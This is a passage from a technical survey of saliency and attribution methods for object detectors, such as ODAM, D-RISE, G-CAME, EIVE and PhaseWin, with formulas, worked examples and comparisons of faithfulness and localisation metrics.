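The two methods differ when a channel has gradients of both signs. Suppose a channel has two cells with gradients (−1, 3) and activations (2, 2). DetGrad-CAM multiplies these cell by cell to get (−2, 6), then sets the negative value to zero, giving (0, 6). SSGrad-CAM multiplies the activations by the average gradient, 1, and by the space map, (1/3, 1), giving (0.67, 2). The first cell lowered the score, but SSGrad-CAM shows it as evidence for the detection because the space map discards the gradient's sign.

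SSGrad-CAM++ changes the channel weights. An average depends on how many cells a feature covers: a gradient of 1 in 4 cells out of 100 gives a weight of 0.04, and the same gradient in 25 cells gives 0.25. Small but important features therefore fade. Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, had addressed this for classifiers with a weighted combination of the positive gradients, and Yamauchi adapts their derivation to detectors:

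$$w_k = \sum_{i,j} \alpha^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)$$

$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2M^k_{ij}\dfrac{\partial^2 y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} + \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}M^k_{ab}\dfrac{\partial^3 y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}}$$

The mask $M$ is 1 in the cells from which the detector computes the box's score, such as the region that Faster R-CNN pools for a proposal, and 0 elsewhere. It affects only the channel weights, while the space map still determines which cells the heatmap highlights. On a photograph of a teddy bear, SSGrad-CAM highlighted little more than the area around the nose, and SSGrad-CAM++ also highlighted the eyes and ears.

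Yamauchi compared the methods' localisation scores using Faster R-CNN on COCO. The brightest point of the map fell inside the labelled box for 98.1% of detections with SSGrad-CAM++, against 91.1% with SSGrad-CAM and 91.6% with ODAM. The share of the whole map that fell within the object's exact outline was 51.2% for SSGrad-CAM++, 50.9% for SSGrad-CAM and 54.6% for ODAM. The new weights in SSGrad-CAM++ seem to have improved where the map peaks more than where the rest of it lies.

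G-CAME, by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *G-CAME*, restricts the map more directly. One-stage detectors usually make their final prediction with a 1-by-1 convolution, which takes its input from a single cell. The gradient at the layer before it is therefore zero everywhere except in that cell. G-CAME uses the cell as the centre of a bell-shaped mask $G$ and multiplies every weighted channel by it:

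$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\alpha_k>0} G^k\circ(\alpha_k A^k)\;-\sum_{\alpha_k<0} G^k\circ(\alpha_k A^k)\Big), \qquad G^k = e^{-r^2/2\sigma_k^2}$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the Grad-CAM weight and $r$ is the distance from the central cell. Nguyen and colleagues explain that they subtract the channels with negative weights because these lower the score. But the terms in the second sum are already negative, so the formula as printed adds their size to the map. A channel that argues against the detection makes the map brighter.

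The width of the mask depends on the strength of the gradient and on the size of the grid, not directly on the size of the box. For a grid of $h$ by $w$ cells on an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels, it is approximately

$$\sigma_k \approx \frac{6\,R\,\log S}{\sqrt{hw}-1}, \qquad R = \log|\text{average gradient}|, \qquad S = \sqrt{\frac{HW}{hw}}$$

Suppose the image has 640 by 640 pixels, the grid has 80 by 80 cells, and the gradient is 0.5 in the central cell and 0 elsewhere. The average gradient is 0.5 / 6,400, so $R$ is −9.5, and $\log S$ is 2.1. The width is about 1.5 cells, or 12 pixels, ignoring the minus sign because the mask depends only on the square of the width. The mask falls to about 1% of its central value 36 pixels from the center.

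The table shows how each method treats one cell and the map it produces for the right boat. The table uses the smoothing from the example above for ODAM and a mask half a cell wide for G-CAME.

| Method | Weight given to one cell of a channel | Map of the right boat |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient of the channel | (1, 1) |
| DetGrad-CAM | Gradient of that cell | (0, 2) |
| FullGrad-CAM, one detection | Gradient of that cell, then rescaling | (0, 1) |
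| ODAM | Gradient smoothed over nearby cells | (0.4, 1.6) |
| SSGrad-CAM | Average gradient times the cell's relative gradient size | (0, 1) |
| G-CAME | Size of the average gradient times a Gaussian mask | (0.14, 1) |

### How much of the map falls on other objects

Zhao and Chan distinguish between explaining which features led to the prediction and explaining which object the detector found. For the second, they propose the object discrimination index, which is the sum of the map's values inside all the other labelled objects divided by the sum inside all objects, including the target. In the boat example, the index is 50% for Grad-CAM, 0% for DetGrad-CAM and 20% for the smoothed ODAM map.

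They measured the index with FCOS on COCO and on CrowdHuman, a dataset of crowd images averaging 22.6 people each. They also ran a user study on CrowdHuman, in which participants saw a map and drew a box around the object they thought the detector had found. The comparison includes D-RISE, a masking method by Petsiuk and colleagues that hides random parts of the image thousands of times and records how the detection changes.

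| Method | Index, COCO outlines | Index, COCO boxes | Index, CrowdHuman boxes | Correct answers in user study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.7% | 77.0% | 91.4% | 14.2% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 73.2% | 77.3% | 92.0% | 18.8% |
| D-RISE | 66.3% | 71.0% | 95.3% | 60.7% |
| ODAM | 19.5% | 34.8% | 56.9% | 94.0% |

ODAM performs much better than the other methods on every measure. Its index is higher for boxes than for outlines because boxes overlap, so part of the target object also lies inside its neighbours' boxes. D-RISE has the worst index on CrowdHuman, but people identified the right person from its maps four times as often as from Grad-CAM's, so the index does not capture something that people can see in a map.

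It also ignores the background completely. A map with 90% of its weight on the sky and 10% on the right boat would get a perfect score of 0%. On the other hand, a detector may rely on a person to recognise the surfboard underneath, and a map that correctly marks the person gets a worse score for it. A low index is good evidence that a map separates objects, but not that it is faithful. (ODAM also did better than D-RISE on deletion and insertion, which test faithfulness more directly.)

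The gradient methods are much faster than masking. Zhao and Chan report about 2 milliseconds for one ODAM map on FCOS, against roughly 3 minutes to process an image with 5,000 D-RISE masks. The running time depends on the detector and on how far back the gradient is propagated. In *EIVE*, Xiang, Li and Dai (2026) measured 0.17 to 0.25 seconds per ODAM map for five transformer detectors on COCO, using gradients at the end of the backbone.

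### Training a detector to produce separate maps

ODAM maps still spread onto neighbours in a crowd. Odam-Train, a training scheme by Zhao and Chan, penalises the detector for this. During training, several candidate boxes usually match each labelled object. For object $p$, let $H_{\text{best}}$ be the map of the candidate with the highest IoU, $H_n$ the map of any candidate for the same object, and $H_m$ the map of a candidate for a different object. The scheme adds a consistency loss and a separation loss:

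$$L_{\text{con}} = \sum_p\sum_n -\log\cos(H_{\text{best}}, H_n), \qquad L_{\text{sep}} = \sum_p\sum_m -\log\big(1-\cos(H_{\text{best}}, H_m)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two maps have the same pattern and 0 when they share no cells. Suppose the best candidate for the right boat has the map (0, 2) and another candidate for the same boat has (1, 2). Their cosine is 0.89, and the consistency loss is 0.11. A candidate for the left boat with the map (2, 1) has a cosine of 0.45 with (0, 2), which adds a separation loss of 0.59. That loss falls to 0 if training changes the left boat's map to (2, 0). The full training loss is the detector's usual loss plus the sum of the consistency and separation losses divided by the number of pairs of maps.

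Odam-Train reduced the index from 56.9% to 51.3% on CrowdHuman, but only from 19.5% to 18.7% on COCO outlines. Detection accuracy on CrowdHuman changed by at most 0.3 points of average precision. The faithfulness scores became slightly worse. Zhao and Chan suspect that faithfulness conflicts with limiting the map to the target object, because such a map implies a detector that doesn't use context. Odam-Train produces a different detector, trained to keep its gradients on the object, rather than a better picture of an existing one.

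Zhao and Chan also used the maps to improve NMS, which can delete the boxes of real people who stand close together in a crowd. Their version, Odam-NMS, keeps two heavily overlapping boxes if the correlation between their maps is 0.2 or less. It also deletes a box that overlaps little with another if the correlation exceeds 0.8, since both boxes probably show the same person. Among people whose boxes overlap heavily, the share detected rose from 61.6% to 75.1% with FCOS and from 64.2% to 68.2% with Faster R-CNN. With Odam-NMS, FCOS took 0.178 seconds per image instead of 0.114.

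This is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how a map should look. If the maps carried no information about which person a box belongs to, using them would have made detection worse. The information was less reliable without Odam-Train. With the same two thresholds, the miss rate rose from 45.5% to 54.0% on an ordinarily trained FCOS but fell to 44.5% with Odam-Train.

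### Reading maps from a transformer's attention

ODAM also works on DETR, using features from the last backbone stage. Zhao and Chan found that its maps for DETR concentrated more on the extremities of objects than its maps for convolutional detectors did. Transformer detectors already compute something like an instance-specific map, because each object query collects information from the image through cross-attention, which assigns a weight to every cell of the encoded image grid. EIVE, by Xiang and colleagues, uses these weights as the explanation and needs no gradients.

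In decoder layer $l$ of a detector such as DETR, the computation is

$$W_l = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{Q_{l-1}K^\top}{\sqrt d}\Big), \qquad H_l = W_l V$$

$Q_{l-1}$ contains the current query vectors, $K$ and $V$ are two projections of the encoded image, and $d$ is the length of the vectors that the layer compares. Each row of $W_l$ contains one query's weights, one per cell, which add up to 1. Arranging the row as a grid gives a map for that query. Newer detectors such as Deformable DETR use only a few sampled points on grids of several sizes, so EIVE places each weight at its sampling point, enlarges the grids to the size of the image, and averages them.

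To explain a detection, EIVE first finds the query responsible for it. It multiplies each query's probability for the target class by the IoU between its box and the target box, and takes the query with the highest product in the last layer. It then collects that query's maps $M_l$ from all six decoder layers. The weight $\bar w_l$ of each layer depends on how well the query already matched the target there. EIVE combines the maps in two ways and takes the geometric mean of the results:

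$$S_{\text{arith}} = \sum_l \bar w_l M_l, \qquad S_{\text{geom}} = \exp\Big(\sum_l \bar w_l \log (M_l + \epsilon)\Big), \qquad S = \sqrt{S_{\text{arith}}\circ S_{\text{geom}} + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Suppose two layers have equal weight, and a cell on the object has the value 0.4 in both. Its final value is also 0.4. A cell in the surroundings has the value 0.4 in one layer and 0.01 in the other. Its arithmetic mean is 0.205 and its geometric mean is 0.063, so its final value is 0.11. The formula therefore gives higher values to cells that the query attends to in every layer and suppresses context that it attends to in only one.

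Xiang and colleagues tested EIVE on five transformer detectors. On COCO it took 0.04 to 0.08 seconds per object, about a third of ODAM's time, and its maps were far more concentrated. On Deformable DETR, 91.6% of the map lay inside the labelled box, compared with 30.1% for ODAM. EIVE's advantage in faithfulness was much smaller. Its insertion score for the class was 0.387, compared with 0.273 for ODAM, but its deletion score, where lower is better, was nearly the same (0.321 compared with 0.332). On two of the other detectors, Conditional DETR and DAB-DETR, ODAM had the better deletion score.

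Much of the concentration comes from how EIVE combines the layers. On Deformable DETR, a plain average put 74.5% of the map inside the box. Xiang and colleagues compared these ways of combining layers only on localisation and compactness, so their comparison doesn't show whether the suppressed context had influenced the detections.

They also propose a training loss, $-\log\big(M_{\text{rel}}/(M_{\text{rel}}+M_{\text{far}})\big)$, where $M_{\text{rel}}$ is the attention in or near the labelled box and $M_{\text{far}}$ is the attention far from it. For Deformable DETR with 800-pixel images, the loss raised the share of the map inside the box from 79.5% to 93.8% and mAP from 38.2% to 39.6%. As with Odam-Train, the network has learned to keep its map in the box, so the higher share isn't evidence that the mapping method finds the right place.

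### Does attention explain a prediction?

The argument for using attention weights is that the detector itself uses them. Each query collects features from the image through cross-attention, whereas gradients are computed afterwards as an extra step. Each query also yields one detection, so its map is specific to that instance without a mask.

Zhao and Chan, writing before EIVE, objected that attention shows which features correlate with a query, with no guarantee that later layers use them. In the formula for $H_l$, a cell's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by its value vector, but the map contains only the weight. If two cells have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 but values of 0.1 and 2, their contributions are 0.06 and 0.8, so the attention map would rank them in the wrong order. Later layers can also ignore part of the result.

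Zhao and Chan compared attention with ODAM on DETR. In an image with a remote control, attention in the encoder, which processes the image before it reaches the queries, covered much of the surroundings. ODAM's map for the class score indicated that the prediction used less of this context. The decoder's attention to a zebra highlighted all of its extremities at once, while ODAM gave a separate map for each edge of the box. An attention map can't separate the edges this way because the same weights serve the class and all four coordinates. ODAM is itself only an approximation, so a disagreement between the two methods does not prove that attention is wrong.

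Xiang and colleagues accept that raw attention often fails to reflect the true basis of a decision. They combine layers in response, which makes the map more stable but does not add the missing information about values and later layers. Their deletion and insertion results are better support, because those tests change the image and observe how the detector responds. On that evidence, cross-attention is about as good a guide as ODAM on transformer detectors and often better, but the difference is much smaller than one would expect from how neat the maps look.

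### Can these maps reveal a distant cause?

The main objection to instance-specific maps is that a method can make them look specific simply by keeping them near the box. G-CAME is the clearest case, because its mask removes nearly everything more than a few cells from the centre. On YOLOX, a one-stage detector, 67.1% of its map fell inside the labelled box, compared with 18.4% for D-RISE, but the mask made a high score almost certain whatever the detector had used. G-CAME also could not show a cause on the far side of the image. This matters especially for adversarial inputs, because Saha and colleagues hid objects from YOLOv2 with a patch in the corner of the image that did not touch the objects.

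Saha and colleagues' argument for DetGrad-CAM suggests that no mask is necessary, because a detector learns to locate objects as well as classify them, so its gradients already contain information about location. DetGrad-CAM and ODAM will mark a distant cell if it has a large gradient and a large activation. For example, one of Zhao and Chan's images shows a person repairing a wheel near two parked motorcycles, and the detector reported a third motorcycle on top of the person. ODAM's map for the false detection highlighted parts of the two parked motorcycles. A map restricted to the false box would have shown only the person, which would do little to explain the detection.

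The reply is right about the formula, but the result also depends on the layer. In the boat example, the right boat's score depends only on the right cell of the last layer. Suppose the previous layer has activations (2, 1) and the network computes that right cell as 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2, so half of its value comes from the left cell. At the last layer, DetGrad-CAM still gives (0, 2). One layer earlier, the gradient is (0.5, 1) and the map is (1, 1), which correctly divides the score between the two cells. Grad-CAM produced the same map by mistake at the last layer, so the map alone can't show whether the left boat mattered.

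Zhao and Chan compared layers on FCOS and Faster R-CNN and found that later layers gave smoother and more concentrated maps. Part of that concentration probably comes from the detector's architecture. In a one-stage detector, only one cell in the last layer before the prediction has a gradient, and in Faster R-CNN the second stage pools features only from inside the proposal. An earlier layer can show more context, but its map is noisier.

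Even an earlier layer has limits, because a cell of a feature map draws on more of the image than the region it lines up with. Saha and colleagues note that the units in YOLO's final layer take in information from the whole image. In a late layer, the cell on the right boat may already be influenced by a patch in the opposite corner. The map will then highlight the boat, and enlarging it to the size of the image will make the boat's own pixels look responsible. Checking whether they are requires changing those pixels, and the ones in the corner, and running the detector again.

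## Measuring whether a map is faithful to the detector

D-RISE builds an attribution map by changing an image's pixels and rerunning the detector thousands of times. The deletion and insertion tests also change pixels and rerun the detector, but they do so to score maps from any method.

### Faithfulness, placement and persuasiveness

A map is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the detector used. Many evaluations instead measure how much of the map falls on the labelled object, or how convincing people find the map.

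The pointing game measures the share of maps whose brightest pixel lies inside the object's labelled box or outline. The energy-based pointing game measures the share of a map's total weight that lies inside the box. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that such scores rest on the assumption that the detector used only the object and not its context.

The sink example shows how the assumption that the evidence lies inside the labelled box can fail, because the detector used a tap outside it. The tap showed up even when D-RISE's maps were averaged over all the sinks the detector found. Suppose the tap supplies 60% of the evidence for one sink and the basin supplies 40%. A perfectly faithful map would have its brightest pixel on the tap, so it would miss in the pointing game and score 40% in the energy-based version. A program that ignored the detector and coloured in the labelled box would score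 100% on both.

Published evaluations sometimes mix faithfulness with localisation. Zhao and Chan list "visual explanation accuracy" among their measures of faithfulness, but it is the IoU between the bright part of the map and the object's labelled outline, so it measures localisation.

User studies measure how persuasive a map is. Zhao and Chan asked 40 people to rank maps from four methods by how reasonably they explained the detection of an object. ODAM came first in 53.8% of the 1,200 rankings and D-RISE in 35.1%. The participants could not know how the detector had found the object, so they could only judge whether a map matched their own idea of how to find it.

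Petsiuk and colleagues showed people D-RISE maps from YOLOv3 and from the much less accurate YOLOv3-Tiny, for 242 objects that both had detected correctly. People preferred the map from the more accurate detector in 50.2% of answers and the other map in 27.4%. Because the same method produced both maps, the preference must reflect some difference between the detectors. Zhao and Chan found a smaller gap with ODAM and two versions of FCOS (38.2% against 28.6%). These results suggest that the maps depend on the detector, but if the more accurate detector had relied on the background, people would probably have preferred the other detector's maps, even if the maps showed that reliance correctly.

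### How D-RISE works

D-RISE adapts RISE, a method for classifiers, and needs only the detector's inputs and outputs. It starts by making random masks. For a 640 by 640 pixel image, it fills a 16 by 16 grid with ones and zeros, each with probability 0.5. It then enlarges the grid smoothly to 680 by 680 pixels and cuts out a 640 by 640 window at a random position, so the borders between cells fall in a different place each time. Multiplying the image by the mask blacks out about half of it.

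The detector then runs on every masked image and returns a set of candidate boxes. D-RISE compares each candidate $d_j$ with the target detection $d_t$:

$$s(d_t, d_j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t\rVert\,\lVert P_j\rVert}\cdot O_j$$

$L$ is the box, $P$ the list of class probabilities and $O$ the objectness score, which D-RISE leaves out for detectors that don't produce one. The middle factor is the cosine between the two lists of probabilities, which is 1 when they have the same proportions. If a candidate has an IoU of 0.8 with the target, a class cosine of 0.95 and an objectness of 0.9, its similarity is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.684. Because the factors are multiplied, a candidate has to match in every respect to score high. With an IoU of 0.1 and the other two factors unchanged, the similarity would be 0.086.

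Each mask $M_i$ gets a weight $w_i$, the highest similarity among the candidates in its image. The attribution map is the weighted sum of the masks:

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i M_i, \qquad w_i = \max_j s(d_t, d^i_j)$$

Suppose a picture has three regions, a tap, a basin and a wall, and eight masks cover every combination of visible regions. A mask's weight is 0.684 when the tap and basin are both visible, 0.3 for the tap without the basin, 0.2 for the basin without the tap, and 0 when both are hidden. Adding the weights of the masks in which each region is visible gives the tap 2 × (0.684 + 0.3) = 1.97 and the basin 1.77. The wall has no effect on the weights but still gets 1.18, because it is visible in half of the masks with nonzero weight.

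Subtracting the map's lowest value doesn't fully remove this constant, because random masks give each patch of wall a slightly different total. These differences leave speckles in the background. A finer grid shows more detail but needs more masks to limit the speckles. Petsiuk and colleagues mostly used 5,000 masks, which took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN. One run is enough for all the detections in an image, since only the similarity scores differ between them.

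### Missed objects and crowds

The D-RISE formula doesn't require the target to come from the detector. A user can specify a box and a class, set the objectness to 1, and use D-RISE to find the regions that bring any candidate closer to that description.

In one image the detector missed a backpack, and D-RISE's map for the missed detection highlighted the straps. Petsiuk and colleagues interpret such a map as a sign that the detector recognised relevant features but discarded the object later, for instance in NMS. If the map highlights nothing relevant, the detector may never have learned the features. This diagnosis works best with access to the candidate boxes before thresholding. If the software returns only final boxes, few masked images will produce a box labelled "backpack", and nearly all the mask weights will be close to zero.

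To explain wrong detections, Petsiuk and colleagues made one map for the detector's answer and one for the correct answer, then subtracted one from the other. The difference indicated that the surroundings had led the detector to label a television as a microwave, and that an umbrella's handle had led it to extend the umbrella's box.

D-RISE does badly on crowds. On CrowdHuman, where the only class is "person", the brightest pixel in its map fell inside the right box for 1.5% of detections, against 95.5% for ODAM. On COCO the figures were 82.6% and 91.9%. Zhao and Chan explain that class probabilities carry little information when there are few classes. With only one class, the cosine similarity between two detections' class probabilities is always 1, because each is a single positive number. FCOS, the detector in this test, makes a prediction at every location, so a masked image may still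 produce a candidate with the right box and a confidence of 0.02. Without an objectness factor, D-RISE would count that candidate as a near-perfect match, and the mask weights would hardly depend on what each mask hid. Boxes of overlapping neighbours also match the target fairly well.

Even so, 1.5% is surprisingly low, given that people identified the right person from D-RISE's maps 60.7% of the time. The pointing game uses only the brightest pixel, so one bright speckle can make an otherwise readable map fail.

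Multiplying the IoU by the candidate's confidence would remove part of the problem. Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024) made this change in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, but for a different reason. The standard interface of the detector YOLOv8 returns only the most likely class for each box, so they could not compute the cosine.

### Deletion, insertion and D-Deletion

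The deletion test removes pixels in the order that a map ranks them and tracks the detection's score. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better. Suppose removing successive quarters of the image reduces a detection's score from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. The area is 0.21. If a different map ranks the background first, the score might go from 0.9 to 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0, for an area of 0.61.

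Insertion adds pixels to an empty or blurred image in the same order, and a higher score is better. Both tests use only the order of the pixels, so doubling every value in a map changes neither result.

Deletion measures whether the highlighted regions are necessary for the detection, and insertion measures whether they are sufficient. These can come apart. Imagine a detector that recognises a dog either from its ears and nose together or from its legs and tail together. The score is 1 if at least one complete pair is visible and 0 otherwise. The table compares two maps that rank the four parts differently:

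| Order of importance in the map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ears, nose, legs, tail | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Ears, legs, nose, tail | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The first order scores better on insertion because adding the ears and nose is enough to detect the dog. The second scores better on deletion because removing the ears and legs breaks both pairs. The scores differ even though neither map is wrong about the detector.

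With a classifier, the score to follow is obvious. A detector returns a new list of boxes at every step, and the tester needs a rule for which box to follow. Andres and colleagues compare two rules. Plain deletion takes the highest-scoring box of the target class $C_t$ anywhere in the image. D-Deletion also requires the box to overlap the original detection $d_t$ by more than a threshold $\gamma$:

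$$\text{D-Deletion} = \mathrm{AUC}\Big\{\max_j\big[O^k_j\cdot\mathbb{1}\{C^k_j=C_t\}\cdot\mathbb{1}\{\mathrm{IoU}(d_t,d^k_j)>\gamma\}\big]\Big\}_{k=1}^{K}$$

Here $k$ is the step number, $O_j^k$ is the score of box $j$ at step $k$, and AUC is the area under the curve. If a map correctly marks one of two people and the test removes that person, plain deletion still records the other person's 0.9, while D-Deletion records 0 because it follows the matched detection. Andres and colleagues found no earlier formal definition of deletion for detectors, although DExT had used a very similar rule in 2022.

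The choice of scoring rule can change a score twentyfold. In photographs of a battery kit with several identical batteries, D-RISE's maps for individual batteries scored 0.621 on plain deletion and 0.031 on D-Deletion. RISE, which makes one map for the whole class, scored 0.766 and 0.436. The dataset has seven images, and Andres and colleagues tested on all of them, including the training images, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the metric than for ranking the methods.

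The other dataset has at most one robot gripper per image, so plain deletion and D-Deletion should give nearly the same score. Yet D-RISE's maps for the gripper scored 0.278 on plain deletion and 0.006 on D-Deletion. The detector must have kept detecting a gripper after the test removed the important pixels, but in a box that no longer matched the original. The masking itself may have caused this.

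### Results for D-RISE and ODAM

Petsiuk and colleagues compared D-RISE with two gradient methods on all of YOLOv3's detections in the COCO validation set:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game, boxes | Pointing game, outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.0464 | 0.4561 | 73.0% | 52.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0762 | 0.4050 | 52.3% | 42.1% |
| D-RISE | 0.0440 | 0.5622 | 96.6% | 84.6% |

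D-RISE is far ahead in the pointing game and clearly ahead on insertion, but on deletion it beats the plain gradient by only 0.0024. The comparison also favours D-RISE because insertion and deletion both track the similarity score that D-RISE uses to weight its masks. That score includes the box and the objectness, while the gradient methods explained only the class probability.

Zhao and Chan tested ODAM on FCOS:

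| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 92.79 | 36.78 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 92.52 | 36.18 |
| D-RISE | 73.35 | 43.35 |
| ODAM | 72.68 | 50.33 |
| ODAM on a detector trained with Odam-Train | 74.45 | 46.66 |

ODAM and D-RISE perform almost equally well on deletion, and ODAM performs better on insertion. Both easily outperform the class-specific methods, as expected, because when a map spreads over several people, many of the first removals fall on the wrong person.

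Scores are comparable only within each table. D-RISE appears in both, with a deletion score of 0.044 in one and 73.35 in the other, which is still about 17 times larger after dividing by 100. The tables use different detectors, and Zhao and Chan tracked the detector's confidence, in percent, instead of the similarity score. They also replaced removed pixels with random values and included only objects that the detector had boxed with an IoU above 0.9. Quoting another paper's deletion score as a baseline is therefore probably a mistake.

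### The ODExAI benchmark

A shared benchmark avoids some of these problems. Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao (2025), in *ODExAI*, ran three methods under the same settings on two detectors, YOLOX and Faster R-CNN, and two datasets, COCO and PASCAL VOC. The methods were D-RISE, G-CAME and D-CLOSE. D-CLOSE also hides random parts of the image, but it hides segments that follow the image's contents, at several scales, and combines the resulting maps. Both masking methods used 2,000 masks. These are the results on COCO:

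| Detector and method | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion | Pointing game | Weight inside the box | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX, D-CLOSE | 0.908 | 0.027 | 0.881 | 87.9% | 35.5% | 70.1 |
| YOLOX, D-RISE | 0.812 | 0.043 | 0.769 | 86.6% | 18.5% | 98.7 |
| YOLOX, G-CAME | 0.703 | 0.059 | 0.644 | 94.3% | 67.2% | 0.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, D-CLOSE | 0.912 | 0.049 | 0.863 | 88.5% | 36.1% | 71.4 |
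| Faster R-CNN, D-RISE | 0.867 | 0.152 | 0.715 | 84.1% | 20.7% | 99.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, G-CAME | 0.718 | 0.169 | 0.549 | 96.1% | 70.1% | 0.5 |

G-CAME has the best localisation scores and the worst faithfulness scores on both detectors, and the same holds on PASCAL VOC. Its Gaussian mask largely guarantees good localisation. These results are the clearest evidence from detectors that a localisation score cannot replace a measure of faithfulness.

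On COCO, D-CLOSE beats D-RISE on both placement and faithfulness, so better placement does not always mean lower faithfulness, although Nguyen and colleagues describe the results as a set of trade-offs. The benchmark is small, and they call it a toy experiment. They measure how concentrated a map is by dividing its highest value by its mean. On COCO with YOLOX, G-CAME had the lowest ratio, 2.84, compared with 25.02 for D-CLOSE. This looks odd because G-CAME uses a Gaussian mask to confine its map to a small area, which should produce a high ratio.

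### Searching for the regions directly

D-RISE samples masks at random and adds up the results. Region search instead looks for the order of regions that does best when the detector sees them one after another. The software first divides the image into $n$ regions $U$ of similar colour, usually 50 or 100. If $v(S)$ is the detection's score when only the regions in $S$ are visible, the search maximises

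$$F(S) = v(S) + 1 - v(U\setminus S)$$

The first term rewards regions that are sufficient for the detection, and the rest of the formula rewards regions whose removal destroys it. Greedy search tries every remaining region at each step and keeps the one that raises $F$ most. For $n$ regions, this takes $n(n+1)/2$ trials with two detector runs each, so a single map with 100 regions needs 10,100 runs.

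*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by not rescoring every region at every step. It scans all the remaining regions once, accepts the best, and sorts the others into groups by how their gains compare with the best region's. Suppose the best region raised $F$ by 0.40 and the thresholds are 50% and 5%. Regions with a gain of at least 0.20 enter a pool of strong candidates, regions at or below 0.02 drop out, and the rest wait for the next scan. PhaseWin then rescores only a small window of the strongest candidates in the pool. When their gains fall too far below the reference, it starts a new scan.

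They tested it on correct COCO detections by Grounding DINO, a transformer detector that finds objects from text descriptions. The number after a search method is the number of regions:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Pointing game | Detector runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.244 | 0.153 | 17.5% | not reported |
| ODAM | 0.310 | 0.052 | 54.3% | not reported |
| Random masks, as in D-RISE | 0.441 | 0.040 | 95.0% | 5,000 |
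| Greedy search, 50 | 0.520 | 0.038 | 98.4% | 2,549 |
| PhaseWin, 50 | 0.479 | 0.042 | 98.9% | 537 |
| Greedy search, 100 | 0.546 | 0.038 | 98.9% | 10,100 |
| PhaseWin, 100 | 0.514 | 0.041 | 98.9% | 2,853 |

With 50 regions, PhaseWin reaches 92% of greedy search's insertion score with about a fifth of the runs. It is better than random masks on insertion and slightly worse on deletion. It also works on objects the detector missed. With 100 regions, its insertion score for such objects in COCO was 0.216, slightly above greedy search's 0.210.

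ODAM beat D-RISE on insertion by 7 points on FCOS, but in this table it is far behind random masks. The detector is different, and this test averages each map over whole regions before ranking the regions, which loses fine detail. The target may also matter, since ODAM usually explains a class score and the test follows the detection as a whole. Whatever the reason, a method's rank on one detector does not seem to carry over to another.

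Earlier work on greedy search relied on a guarantee for submodular functions, where each addition helps less the more is already there. Gu and colleagues prove that $F$ is submodular only in a trivial case. Showing a region $e$ first and showing it last both raise $F$ by the same amount, $v(\{e\}) - v(\varnothing) + v(U) - v(U\setminus\{e\})$. Under submodularity, the gain from $e$ can never grow as more regions are shown, so if the first and last gains are equal, the gain must be constant. Every region would then contribute a fixed amount regardless of what else is visible, which is not how detectors behave. PhaseWin has its own guarantees, but they assume, among other things, that revealing another region never lowers $F$. That assumption could easily fail in a detector, for example when a newly visible neighbour's box suppresses the target's box in NMS.

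Greedy search also has trouble choosing its first region when evidence works only in combination. For the imaginary dog detector, no single part changes the score, so every first choice scores the same. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, offer two ways to choose a better starting set. CoPAIR merges the regions into larger groups and tries the groups singly and in pairs. TRACE repeatedly samples sets of exactly $k$ regions, each time making regions from the highest-scoring sets more likely to appear in the next round. With $k = 2$, it could find the ears and nose together.

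Both were tested on image classifiers and on language models that accept images, so whether they help with detectors is unknown. On correctly classified ImageNet images, starting greedy search from TRACE raised the insertion score from 0.841 to 0.848 for the classifier ResNet-101 and from 0.668 to 0.685 for the ResNet version of CLIP. The deletion score got worse, going from 0.130 to 0.142 for ResNet-101 and from 0.046 to 0.072 for CLIP. By default, TRACE scores only whether a set of regions is sufficient, so it improves insertion, which tests sufficiency, but worsens deletion, which tests necessity.

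### Do removed pixels make the test unfair?

Blacking out part of an image can lower the detector's score because the result is unlike anything it saw in training, not because the evidence is gone. The shape of the hole also affects the score, so two maps that mark equally important pixels can get different results if one map's pixels form a compact block and the other's are scattered dots. An additional problem for detectors is that the edge of a hole can look like an object. This may be why YOLOv8 still reported a gripper after the test had removed the gripper's important pixels.

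One way to make the altered images familiar to the network is to retrain it on images with the pixels removed, as ROAR does. But the test then measures a different network, which may have learned to use whatever evidence remained. This is a serious drawback when the goal is to explain one detection made by one existing detector.

Varying the replacement is a less demanding way to address the problem. If one map scores better than another with black pixels, random values and blur, the result is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of any one replacement. A map that ranks regions at random is also a useful baseline, because it shows how fast the score falls when the test removes arbitrary parts of the image. Neither precaution removes the problem. D-RISE and region search are especially exposed to it because they build their maps from altered images and are then tested on altered images. An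 artefact that affects both stages in the same way would make a map appear faithful.

### Tuning a method to the test

Region search maximises almost exactly what insertion and deletion measure, so its high scores are partly a result of its design. *PhaseWin* (Gu et al.) describes greedy search as the strongest "raw optimizer" for these tests and treats the close match between method and test as a strength. This view has some merit, because if faithfulness means that showing the marked regions restores the detection and hiding them destroys it, a method that searches for such regions is searching for the right thing.

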